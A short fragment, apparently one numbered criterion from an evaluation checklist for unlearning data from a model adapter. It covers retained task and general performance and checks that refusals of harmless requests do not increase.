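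8. **Useful ability.** Scores on the adapter's own task, on subjects close to the deleted data and on general tests stay within the range of the references. The model writes fluently and does not refuse harmless requests more often than they do.
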